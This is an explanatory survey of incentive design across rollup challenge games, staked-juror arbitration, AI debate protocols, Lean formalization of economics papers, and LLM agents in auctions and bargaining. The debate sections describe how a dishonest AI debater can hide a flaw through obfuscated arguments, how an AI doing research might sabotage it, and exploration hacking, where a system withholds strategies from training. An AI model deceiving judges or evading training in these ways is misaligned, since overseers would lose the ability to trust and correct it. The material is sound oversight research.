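The proofs for rollup disputes assume that at least one honest party takes part. Rollups encourage this by rewarding a successful challenger from the deposit of the proposer who posted the false result. But *Hollow Victory* (Lee, 2025) shows that the proposer can often get the reward back by challenging the false result from a second account. If the winner receives a share α of the deposit D, the proposer loses only (1 − α)D. According to Lee, most rollups pay out nearly all of the deposit. Arbitrum guarantees the winner only 1%, though its governing body can award more.

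A proposer without a second account can auction the right to win the dispute and back the promise with a deposit. Suppose ten challengers each value the reward at between 89 and 100, with all values equally likely. In a second-price auction, the proposer recovers an average of 98 from the winner, who keeps an average of 1 before costs.

Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*, examine whether a reward scheme can ensure both that honest challengers do not expect to lose money when they challenge a false result, and that the cheating proposer and any colluding challengers together lose at least a fraction η of the deposit. In their model, the protocol pays out a share α and destroys the rest, because any money paid to challengers may return to the proposer.

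For example, suppose 4 of 10 challengers collude with the proposer. The deposit is 40, and the coalition must lose at least 80% of it. Each challenge costs 1, half for finding the error and half for carrying the challenge through.

### Why a single prize causes trouble

Suppose the protocol pays 20 to whoever's challenge comes first. The result depends on who decides the order:

- **The proposer sells places in the queue.** A colluding challenger can outbid everyone, because the money goes to the proposer. Honest challengers lose the 0.5 they spent on finding the error.
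- **The people who assemble blocks sell places.** Competition pushes the price up to about 19.5, which is the prize minus the cost of carrying the challenge through. The winner cannot recover the 0.5 already spent.
- **The order is random.** An honest challenger has a one in ten chance of winning, so the expected profit is 0.1 × 19.5 − 0.5 = 1.45. The chance of winning falls as more challengers join, and with 40 of them the expected profit is slightly negative.

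Validity proofs could make a race for a single prize even less fair. A cheating proposer knows where the error is before anyone else, so it can prepare a proof in advance and submit it as soon as the dispute opens.

### What sharing the reward achieves

If all valid challengers share the reward equally, their order no longer matters. With N challengers who each face a cost of at most c, honest challengers break even if αD/N is at least c. If a fraction φ of the challengers collude, the coalition gets back φαD, so it loses enough if φα is at most 1 − η. Both aims are therefore achievable when

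Nc/D ≤ α ≤ min(1, (1 − η)/φ).

In the example, the lower limit is 10 × 1/40 = 0.25 and the upper limit is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. The table leaves out the colluders' own costs.

| Share paid out | Each challenger receives | The coalition gets back | The coalition loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 36 (90%) |
| 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 32 (80%) |
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 24 (60%) |

The deposit in the shared scheme must always be at least Nc, because it has to cover everyone's costs. For example, a deposit of 40 cannot support 41 challengers at a cost of 1 each. Lee and colleagues describe the scheme as scale-free under certain conditions, meaning that the deposit depends on the number of colluders and not on the total number of challengers. Those conditions require colluders to make up at least a fraction 1 − η of the challengers, so a larger total still means more colluders and a larger deposit.

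Awarding a single prize in random order requires a smaller deposit than sharing the prize, because only the winner pays to carry the challenge through. The advantage of sharing is that nobody can profit by controlling the order.

The model also assumes that fewer than half of the challengers work for the proposer, which is hard to guarantee when one person can easily open many accounts. If the proposer added 20 accounts to the example and the protocol paid out half the deposit, each of the 30 challengers would receive 0.67. Honest challengers would lose money, and the coalition would get back 16 instead of 8, before subtracting the cost of its extra challenges.

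The model's largest simplification is that each dispute has a single stage. Real disputes on rollups take many rounds, and each round can bring new costs and opportunities to influence the order of moves. The model also assumes that everyone knows everyone's costs and that the blockchain has room for every challenge.

Lee and colleagues classify BoLD and Dave as single-winner protocols because both prevent duplicate claims. The security proofs for these protocols require only one honest party that can afford to participate, and someone with a lot of money in a rollup may be willing to defend it at a loss. Lee and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which no honest challenger should have to subsidize the others' security, so their impossibility results do not contradict these proofs.

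### Jurors who stake money

A program cannot determine whether a freelancer has finished a job. Kleros, a system on Ethereum, has settled more than 1,000 disputes since 2019 by paying randomly selected jurors to vote. *Accord* (Schuh, 2026) describes a similar system for Solana, another blockchain.

In one of Schuh's examples, a client and a developer disagree over a $2,000 payment. The system selects three jurors, each with a stake of at least 1,000 units of a token, which we can take to be dollars. Each juror first posts a hash of their vote combined with a random number, and reveals both later, so nobody can copy another juror's vote. If two jurors side with the client and one with the developer, and nobody appeals, the minority juror loses $200. The other two split that and the $15 in fees, receiving about $107 each.

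Jurors earn money for matching the final ruling, whether or not it is correct. If a juror thinks an answer will become the final ruling with probability p, the expected payoff from voting for it is

p × (reward) − (1 − p) × (fine).

A juror should therefore vote for the answer they expect to win. This favours the truth if jurors expect one another to recognize it. A juror who believes the developer but expects the others to side with the client has a financial reason to side with the client too.

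Either party can appeal to a larger panel, first of 7 jurors, then 15, then 31. If each juror is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of 3 is right 78% of the time and a majority of 31 about 99%. But if each is right only 40% of the time, going from 3 jurors to 31 lowers accuracy from 35% to 13%. Jurors who rely on the same misleading evidence do not make independent errors, so adding more of them helps less.

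### How much money a jury can safely decide

An attacker can buy enough stake to control the panels, or bribe the jurors. Schuh therefore limits secure value to the cost of a majority stake or the cost of bribery, whichever is lower, and disputes worth more than this are not safe to submit.

The system selects jurors in proportion to their stake. An attacker with 40% of the stake has a 35% chance of controlling a panel of 3 and a 13% chance of controlling a panel of 31. With 60%, the chances are 65% and 87%, so appeals to larger panels help the attacker. If jurors have staked $100,000 in total, half of it costs about $50,000 at market prices. The real cost may be lower, since the attacker can collect fees and fines and resell the tokens, or higher if the attack makes their price collapse. An attacker can also use the same stake in many disputes, so comparing the ceiling with one dispute at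 a time may be too optimistic.

To estimate the cost of bribery, Schuh assumes that the victim appeals every wrong ruling. The attacker then needs a majority on all four panels, or 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 jurors. If each juror wants at least the $5 fee plus the $200 fine, the bribes total $6,150. Because this is less than $50,000, the $6,150 sets the ceiling. But if the victim does not appeal, the attacker needs to bribe only two jurors, for about $410, to win the $2,000. The victim must put down $545 to make all three appeals, part of which is refundable.

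Secret voting does not prevent bribery, because a juror can show the briber their vote and random number, and the briber can check them against the posted hash. In what Schuh calls the p+e attack, the attacker promises to pay jurors who vote for the false answer slightly more than honest jurors would earn, but only if the false answer loses. Voting for the false answer is then better for each juror whatever the others do. If they all vote for it, it wins and the attacker owes nothing. The attacker needs enough money to make the promise credible, but $6,150 is not a true minimum cost. Schuh's defences are the larger panels on appeal and the fall in the token's value after a corrupt ruling.

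A dispute in March 2025 shows that an attacker may not need a majority stake either. Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, settles disputed outcomes through a system called UMA. UMA holds a vote among all its token holders, weighted by tokens held, instead of selecting a jury. Schuh, whose system is an alternative to UMA, reports that one participant with about 25% of the voting power changed the outcome of a $7 million market.

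A quarter of the votes can decide the outcome only if others vote the same way or abstain. Paying voters to agree with the majority can encourage them to follow a large holder whose vote they can predict. With randomly selected jurors, someone with 25% of the stake would control a panel of 3 about 16% of the time and a panel of 31 about 0.1% of the time. Those figures assume the other jurors do not follow the large holder.

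## What has been proved about debate between AI systems?

A referee program can check one step of a computation, but it cannot decide whether a contract is well drafted or a medical study is sound. In a debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers to such a question, and a person judges a small part of the argument. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way to train AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for people to check. Training rewards the winner, so it should favour honesty if honest debaters win.

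### Completeness and soundness

Suppose Alice claims the answer to a question is yes and Bob claims it is no. A debate protocol has completeness c if, whenever the answer is yes, an honest Alice wins with probability at least c, whatever Bob does. It has soundness s if, whenever the answer is no, Alice wins with probability at most s against an honest Bob, whatever she does. The protocol is useful if c is above 1/2 and s is below 1/2. With c = 3/5 and s = 2/5, a single debate is weak evidence, but an honest debater who is right will win most of 101 independent debates at least 98% of the time.

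The 2018 result had c = 1 and s = 0. It showed that a judge with limited time can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Some of these problems may take exponentially many steps, but bisection, as in rollup disputes, needs only 1,000 rounds to narrow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps to one.

Honest debaters must know the correct state halfway through the computation, and finding it could take an exponential number of steps. The 2018 proof therefore assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, which no AI system has.

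### Limiting the honest side's work

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) require that an honest debater be able to win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In their simplest protocol, Alice writes out every step of her argument, Bob points to a mistake, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is.

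Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits the judge has to read. If Alice's computation is a circuit of about a million logic gates, 23 bits are enough. Twenty of them identify the gate that Bob disputes, and three give Alice's values for its output and two inputs. The paper also proves that a similarly small number of bits is enough for every problem that efficient debates can decide, but this proof again assumes all-powerful debaters.

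People don't always agree, so the 2023 paper also has a protocol for uncertain judgments. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and has to exclude studies with clear flaws. For each judgment, the protocol works as follows:

1. Alice states the probability that a human rater would find a flaw, say 3/4.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two and drop any whole part. If the result is at most 3/4, Alice treats the study as flawed and continues.
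3. If Bob thinks the stated probability is wrong, he stops the debate. The judge then puts the question to many raters, and Alice wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 3/4.

Neither side can rig the draw alone, because adding a uniformly random number makes the result uniformly random. If Bob never stops the debate, Alice's final answer stands.

The theorem gives completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5. The number of human judgments grows as K², where K measures how sensitive the final answer is to those judgments. If the probability of every judgment shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer must shift by less than Kδ. K is about 1 for a procedure that returns one of 1,000 judgments at random, and about 1,000 for one that requires 1,000 near-certain judgments all to be "yes". Even when K is 1, the published protocol's constants require about 20 million samples to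 settle one disputed step, so a constant number of judgments can still be far more than any panel could provide.

This theorem has a machine-checked proof in Lean. According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the proof covers the protocol's correctness and the number of times each participant consults human judgment. It does not cover memory use or other computing time. The Lean version has slightly different rules and constants. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, called the theorem "fairly simple" and the paper "just a baby step".

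### Flaws that nobody can find

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a computation that is short for an AI can become infeasibly long when every step is written out in a form that people can judge. Recursive debate is meant to avoid this. Alice splits her claim into subclaims, Bob picks one to dispute, and Alice splits that one in turn, so the two debaters explore only one path through the argument.

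In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on tests of such debates with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, and they called this the obfuscated-argument problem.

Factoring gives a simple example. Let x be the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that x is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. Alice claims that x is prime. To support this, she divides the numbers from 2 to √x into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false but not which. If he guesses a range each round and Alice splits it into ten again, his chance of picking the range with the factor six times in a row is one in a million.

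Honest arguments can be long too, and a dishonest Bob can insist that there must be a mistake somewhere. To the judge, the two situations look almost the same. Barnes and Christiano don't think the factoring trick would defeat debate, because a judge could learn to reject such arguments. But they constructed less recognizable ones for all the physics questions they had been studying. They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it wrong.

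### Prover-estimator debate

A protocol first published in 2025 uses the second possibility. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the corrected version. Bob only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true, rather than find the flaw, and Alice has to show that his estimates are wrong.

1. Alice answers the original question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. The protocol draws yes or no with that probability, and Alice gets a small reward if the draw matches her answer.
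2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. The protocol draws one combination and works out whether the claim would hold.
4. Alice receives a payoff, and Bob receives the same amount with the opposite sign.
5. Alice picks a subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it. In the last round, a human judgment takes the place of the draw.

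Alice's payoff in step 4 is

a(m − p)/ρᵏ,

where p is Bob's earlier probability, m is 1 if the claim holds in the draw and 0 if not, and k is the number of rounds left. Her call a is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The number ρ measures how delicate her argument may be, and the stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round. For example, if Bob gives a claim a probability of 0.9 but his probabilities for the subclaims imply only 0.5, Alice gains an average of 0.4/ρᵏ by calling 0.9 too high.

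In the factoring example, Bob gives "x is prime" a probability of 0. He then says that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and that each is equally likely to contain it. These estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from comparing them. They give each range a 90% chance of containing no factor. If Alice picks one range, calls 90% too low and goes straight to the last round, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, so her average gain is zero. She can gain on average only if she knows more than Bob about where the factor is.

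### Why the argument has to be stable

Bob can use the same tactic against a true claim. Suppose Alice's conclusion needs 100 subclaims, all of which are true. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that he doesn't know which. He then gives each subclaim a 99% probability of being true, which is off by only one percentage point, although he is completely wrong about the conclusion.

The protocol therefore guarantees a win for an honest Alice only if her argument is ρ-stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε when each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. The argument with 100 necessary subclaims has ρ = 100. If a conclusion needs the support of most studies and two thirds support it, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn it, so ρ = 4.

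Stability limits how well Bob can hide an error. If his probability for a claim is off by ε, he must either contradict it in the next round or be off by at least ε/ρ on some subclaim. The stakes there are ρ times as high, so postponing the error does not reduce his loss.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, with d rounds of splitting, an honest Alice who can answer every subclaim and has a stable argument earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average. For any strategy of Alice's, stable or not, some Bob can hold her average payoff to

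(share of questions she answers correctly)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η can be as small as desired if Bob uses more computing power. A dishonest Alice therefore cannot win by obfuscation, but an honest Alice may lose if her only arguments are unstable.

The proof constructs Bob's estimates by starting with equal probabilities and correcting them whenever Alice could tell them apart from the truth. Nobody could run this procedure, because each correction requires the true answers, but the proof shows that a good enough Bob exists and needs only a limited amount of computing power relative to Alice's. The limit contains a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is 512 when q is three and about a billion when q is ten.

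The equilibrium result uses a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other chooses a best response. In every approximate equilibrium where Alice commits first, she answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε. The result requires that stability and Alice's ability to answer the subclaims each fail on at most a fraction ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of questions. With ε = 1%, ρ = 4 and three rounds, Alice is right more than 95% of the time, but each condition can fail on only about one question in 25,000.

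The main theorem of an earlier preprint had an error because the preprint defined stability with conditional probabilities. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and were added as co-authors on the July 2026 version.

### Checking how sensitive an argument is

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) replaced Bob's estimates with a simpler test. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and answers each one. Bob then calculates how easily errors in those answers could reverse the conclusion. If the argument is too sensitive to such errors, Alice loses. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, and they repeat the process on it until they reach a subclaim that a person can judge.

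Bob measures sensitivity by solving a linear program. The program minimizes the total weight assigned to the subclaims, subject to the constraint that any set of errors that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. This minimum, called fractional block sensitivity, equals the smallest ρ for which the argument is stable. Bob then picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, so if Alice's conclusion is false, he picks one with a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ.

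Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, and the majority decides. If the claim is false, at least 17 of the 66 do not actually support it, so Bob has at least a 17 in 66 chance (about 26%) of finding one of these if he picks a paper at random from the 66. If she says only 50 of the 99 support it, a single error could reverse the result and the sensitivity is 50. Bob can then reject the argument without checking any papers.

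With d rounds, a false answer loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, while an honest Alice with a suitable argument never loses. For ρ = 4 and three rounds, this probability is at least 1/64, and 300 debates would expose a false answer more than 99% of the time. If every claim had 99 subclaims, checking the whole argument would take 970,299 judgments.

The method covers the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate but gives stronger guarantees, which apply to each question instead of on average. Honesty is also a dominant strategy for both debaters, so Bob doesn't need a strategy tailored to Alice's.

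Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that can only ask for human judgments, and not examine how people make them, can do much better. When the questions at the end of every path are different, any such protocol needs on the order of ρᵈ judgments. Arguments that depend on every step, such as long mathematical proofs, therefore still require many human judgments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having the debaters prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and using debate for the rest.

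### What the theorems leave to training and judges

All these theorems describe what happens when the debaters play well. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what else a developer would have to show before relying on an AI system trained this way. Their example is a system that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it. The developer has to defend four claims:

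- Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the whole game.
- At such an equilibrium, the system rarely gives wrong answers.
- Continued training keeps the error rate low while the system is in use.
- The remaining errors cannot add up to a disaster.

Debate theorems support part of the second claim. They can show that a short debate reaches the same answer as an exhaustive one in which people judge every branch. The developer must still show that the exhaustive debate would reach the truth.

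For the first claim, Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, in which a system avoids trying certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. For example, Bob might never use a strong counterargument that he wants to keep from people. They don't know how to rule this out, but they consider it better defined than the problem of detecting secret scheming. They propose, for instance, training one debater further while keeping the other fixed, to see whether the first had failed to pursue large rewards. Li and colleagues argue that their protocol should also make training easier, because dominant strategies are easier to reach than a Stackelberg equilibrium.

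Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that most of the theory assumes a known judge and ignores how debaters learn what the judge will accept. They construct cases in which opposing debaters never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. A winning honest strategy can therefore exist without competition leading the debaters to it, though the paper does not show that such cases are common in the training of language models.

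The reliability of human judgment is also disputed. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training, so they focus on systematic ones, such as shared biases, which they hope to reduce with better tools for judges and rules against misleading kinds of claim. But Lechner and colleagues prove that, for any constant d greater than 1, there are problems on which cooperating debaters can make as few as d mistakes with a perfect judge but must make on the order of dk if the judge errs k times. In ordinary online learning, the number of extra mistakes can stay close to k. They assume the judge's errors can fall wherever they do most damage, so random errors may still average out, but their result shows that a low error rate among judges is not enough by itself.

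Even when the verdict is reliable, a debater can choose which true arguments to present. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that this choice can convey information unrelated to the question.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) questions whether two equally capable systems, one of them truthful, will be available. It gives protocols in which a single untrusted system proves its answer to the judge. In one kind, the judge spot-checks a few of the human judgments behind the answer, which works when the answer would stay the same even if a small fraction of them were wrong. These protocols don't need an honest opponent, but like the newer debate protocols, they need arguments that hold despite some errors.

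## How far does a proof about a protocol carry over to its use?

A correct proof can still mislead the people who use a protocol. The formal statement may not express what its author intended, or the real agents may behave differently from those in the theorem.

### Errors in the statement

Suppose someone asks an AI system to prove in Lean that honest bidding is always best in a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays their own bid. The claim is false, because a bidder can gain by bidding less than the item is worth to them. But the AI might add the assumption that nobody gains by bidding below their value. Lean would then accept a proof, since bidding above one's value never helps in this auction. The theorem would be true but useless, and a reader who saw only its title would think honest bidding was always best.

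Garg (2026), in *EconCSLib*, reports that AI systems sometimes assume what they should prove, and that most errors arise in translating a paper's statements into Lean. EconCSLib is a library of Lean proofs for research papers in economics and computation. OpenAI's Codex, an AI agent, writes the code, and Garg has written none of it. On 2 July 2026 the library had 986,391 lines and covered 20 papers fully and 4 partly. It covers the 2004 paper that introduced the envy-cycle procedure only partly, because it assumes some standard results about computational complexity that the paper needs.

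Nobody has to read a million lines to check such a library. For each paper, the agent collects the definitions and theorem statements in one short file, and Lean checks the proofs behind them. The review of that file has four parts:

1. A language model translates each Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the paper.
2. Another model compares this translation with the paper's own statement.
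3. A further check covers the paper as a whole, because in early attempts the meaning of a term could drift between statements that had each passed alone.
4. A person can compare the versions side by side on a dashboard and record a verdict.

In the auction example, the back-translation should reveal the extra hypothesis. But the models that judge the translations are also Codex, so they may repeat the mistakes of the model that wrote the code. People have used the dashboard little so far. "Fully formalized" therefore means that Lean has accepted the proofs and an AI has judged the statements faithful.

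Human review is also harder than it seems, because reviewers must check the definitions a theorem uses as well as its statement. A theorem about convex functions may look right even if the library defines "convex" incorrectly. Garg prints the Lean definition of Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing between uncertain options, and acknowledges that people unfamiliar with Lean, including Garg, would not find its correctness obvious.

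The work has still helped find mistakes. Garg reports no fatal errors in the papers, but several unstated assumptions and some incorrect proofs of true theorems. In one paper, a strict inequality held only if certain probabilities stayed away from 0 and 1.

*EconCSLib* (Bei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an independent library with the same name. It is much smaller, with over 40,000 lines and 1,300 theorems and lemmas, because an expert in both Lean and the subject checks every shared definition and main statement before AI tools help with the proofs. The library includes the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, VCG and cut-and-choose. Bei and colleagues found AI tools very effective at routine proof work, but the tools sometimes wrote statements that did not capture the intended mathematical object.

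Their library also contains precise statements of open problems, such as whether an EFX division always exists for additive valuations. Lean can check that these statements are well formed before anyone has proved them, so researchers and AI systems can agree in advance on what would count as a solution. Garg hopes to use the expert-checked definitions in the larger library, so that users would have to take less on trust.

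### People in truthful mechanisms

A strategyproof mechanism does not guarantee honest reports. In the Israeli psychology match, nearly 20% of applicants obviously misreported, and Barthe and colleagues note that others may have done so in subtler ways.

The way a mechanism collects information can make it easier for participants to see that honesty is their best strategy. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) compares the sealed-bid second-price auction with a clock auction, in which the price rises until only one bidder remains. If everyone bids honestly, the same bidder wins at essentially the same price in both. In experiments, people tend to bid too much in the sealed-bid auction and do better in the clock auction.

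Suppose a piano is worth £600 to Alice and the clock shows £400. If she leaves, she gets nothing. If she stays and plans to leave at £600, at worst she also gets nothing, so she can see that staying is safe. In the sealed auction, the worst result of an honest bid is again nothing, but a bid of £550 could win the piano for £10. To see that the lower bid has no advantage, she has to compare the two bids against each possible rival bid.

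Economists call the clock auction obviously strategyproof, meaning that whenever an agent could depart from the honest strategy, the worst outcome of staying honest is at least as good as the best outcome of departing. This condition is stricter than strategyproofness, and many useful mechanisms cannot meet it.

### AI bidders in a truthful auction

How closely AI agents behave like the rational agents in the theorems depends on the model. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran second-price auctions among three AI agents with private values such as 40, 65 and 90. In all 60 trials, 30 with each of two models, the item went to the agent that valued it most.

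The winning bids were less uniform. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly its value of 90 in all 30 trials. Llama 3.1 8B did so in only one, and its winning bids ranged from 75 to 100. The right agent still won because even 75 is well above 65, so a designer who checked only who won would have found no difference between the models. But a bid of 75 would have lost against a rival who valued the item at 80.

Such results also depend on careful measurement. In an earlier run, Llama 4 Scout seemed less truthful than it was because the software took the first number in each reply as the bid, even when that number was part of the model's reasoning.

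Both of these models are small. Zhu and colleagues tested four other older models, whose values for the item ranged from $0 to $49. The table shows the average difference between a model's bid, or the price at which it left the clock auction, and its true value.

| Model | Sealed second-price auction | Clock auction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
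| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

Some errors don't show up in the averages because bids that are too high cancel out bids that are too low. Unlike people, the models mostly bid too little. They wrote a short plan before each bid, most commonly to bid just below their value to keep a profit margin. That makes sense when winners pay their own bids, but not when they pay the second-highest bid. GPT-4o bid between 82% and 88% of its value on average, whether winners paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid.

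Zhu and colleagues then added a short explanation that a bid determines whether the agent wins but not what it pays. The average size of the error fell from $3.20 to $1.95, yet none of the 600 plans repeated this reason. When asked to consider the worst case, the models wrote about it much more often, but their bids did not measurably improve. A sensible explanation is therefore weak evidence that an agent will bid well.

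More capable models (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) came much closer to the theory, with an average error of only three cents under the ordinary description of the rules. But when the researchers described the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70, while GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were unaffected. Many of Claude's plans under this description correctly derived the best strategy for a different auction, in which winners pay their own bids and each of three bidders should bid two thirds of its value. The proof of strategyproofness covers both descriptions because the rules are the same, but it does not cover how a model interprets them.

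School matching gives similar results. In deferred acceptance, students rank schools, each school provisionally holds its highest-priority applicants, and rejected students apply to their next choice until no one is rejected. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) found that AI agents ranked schools truthfully much more often than people had in comparable experiments. However, the agents were not always more truthful under top trading cycles, which is strategyproof, than under a variant of deferred acceptance that is not. A proof that honesty is optimal is therefore not a reliable guide to which mechanism will get more honest answers.

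### Checking messages as agents send them

Albayaydh and Zhao also built a program that checks each message against the protocol's rules before it reaches the other agent. A designer writes these rules in a form the program can test. The bargaining rules require that agents take turns in order, that their shares of a good add up to no more than the whole, and that nobody changes the deadline. The auction rules require that bids stay secret until bidding closes and that each bidder posts a hash of its bid in advance, so that it cannot change the bid later.

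If a message breaks such a rule, the program returns it to the sender. It delivers legal but suspicious messages with a warning, for example when an offer is worse for the sender than the one it made before. It also keeps a log.

The researchers tested the program on a bargaining problem with 100 units each of two goods, A and B. One agent values A at 2 points per unit and B at 1, and the other values them the other way round. Giving each agent all of its preferred good produces the maximum total of 400 points, while splitting both goods equally produces 300, or 75% of the maximum. The table shows the average share of the maximum in trials that ended in agreement, with the standard deviation in brackets.

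| Model | Free conversation | Fixed message format | Fixed format and checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.3% (10.2) | 75.8% (15.2) | 78.2% (8.3) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76.1% (9.3) | 83.5% (6.6) | 82.8% (5.8) |

The checker made results more consistent but hardly changed the averages. Llama 3.1 8B did little better than an equal split even with the checker. With the fixed format, every trial ended in agreement. Free conversation led to agreement in 93% of trials with Llama 4 Scout and about 97% with Llama 3.1 8B, including agreements that the software missed but the researchers found in the transcripts.

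The checker cannot verify that a bid is honest, because it has access to the messages but not to the agents' private values. A bid of 75 from an agent with a value of 90 breaks no rule, as long as it matches the hash. The checker was running throughout the auction trials in which Llama 3.1 8B misreported its value 29 times out of 30. The researchers could identify these bids as false only because they had assigned the values.

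A runtime check also covers only the messages that agents send through it. Unlike a model checker, it doesn't examine every possible run, so a successful trial doesn't show that the protocol is free of deadlocks or that agents can't profit by lying. It can't detect an agreement two agents reach through another channel.

### Frontier models follow the theory, including its bad outcomes

In some settings, the strongest models behave almost exactly like the agents in the theorems. Yao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?*, tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on a classic contracting problem. A seller can spend $8,000 to adapt a product for one buyer, which raises its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. Once the seller has spent the money, the buyer can offer almost nothing, and the seller should accept because nobody else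 wants the product. A seller who foresees this doesn't adapt the product, so both miss out on a possible gain.

One remedy is an option that lets the buyer purchase the product for $15,000 and allows no sale at any other price. The buyer will use it only if the seller has adapted the product, so the seller earns $7,000 by adapting. In theory, this protection disappears if the buyer can decline the option and make a new offer, but people in a 2011 experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz behaved differently.

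| Contract | Equilibrium prediction | People who adapted | AI sellers that adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no investment | 41.5% | 0% |
| Fixed price of $15,000 | no investment | 23.4% | 0% |
| Option, no renegotiation | investment | 90.9% | 100% |
| Option, renegotiation allowed | no investment | 67.2% | 0% |

The AI percentages cover 288 games per contract. Under the fixed price, every AI buyer refused to sign. Results were nearly the same without the instruction to maximize profit. The comparison with people is less exact because it uses a separate study with a different interface and real payments.

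Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that people treat a contract as a benchmark for what each side deserves, even if a party is free to ignore it. The AI agents apparently did not treat it that way. A contract that works between people may therefore fail between such agents, even though they fully understand it. A proof about rational behaviour was a better guide to how these agents acted than experience with people.

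Agents may still fail to reach good outcomes that the rules allow. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in auctions with three buyers and three sellers. The mechanism ranks bids from highest to lowest and asking prices from lowest to highest, then pairs them in order. Each pair trades at the midpoint if the buyer's bid is at least the seller's asking price. This rule is not strategyproof, because an agent's own bid or asking price affects what it pays or receives.

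When agents knew every buyer's exact value and every seller's exact cost, rather than only the order within each group, Grok 4.7's gains from trade fell from 97.4% of the maximum to 62.1%, and Claude Opus 5.5's fell from 94.6% to 64.1%. Agents demanded more because they knew how much the other side could afford, and many worthwhile trades failed. For example, if a seller with a cost of £200 asks £550 and a buyer with a value of £600 offers £250, they don't trade, although any price in between would benefit both.

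In Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, unavoidable losses come from private information, but here the losses grew when nothing was private. The effect also depends on the model and the task. When two agents bartered goods, disclosing exact values reduced GPT-6 Sol's gains from 97.7% to 90.8% and raised GPT-6 Luna's from 68.9% to 79.0%. A designer would need to test how much to disclose, using the models that will take part.

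### Conflicts between agents with the same goal

Agents with a common interest have no reason to lie, but they still have to make compatible choices. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, November 2026) studies simulated robots that must each reach a different goal on a grid. When several robots want the same goal, each robot's own copy of a language model chooses which of them should have it. If the copies choose the same robot, the conflict is over. Otherwise they try once more, and after a second disagreement the software picks a robot at random.

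For example, robot 1 is 3 steps from goal G and 5 from goal H, while robot 2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. Robot 1 is closer to G, but if it goes there, the team needs 8 steps to finish. If robot 2 takes G instead, the team needs only 5.

Across seven small models and 8,511 conflicts, agreement in the first round ranged from 60.6% for Llama 3.1 8B to 99.0% for Gemma 4 12B. The random choice settled 16.3% of conflicts for Llama 3.1 8B and none for Gemma 4 12B. Every model finished faster on average than a rule that always favoured the lowest-numbered robot.

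The two-round limit guarantees that each conflict ends. Without a limit, a group of models could keep revising their answers indefinitely. But the agents were copies of the same model and were told so in their instructions, so the experiment provides no evidence about agents that use different models or have opposed interests.

### Agents that read each other's code

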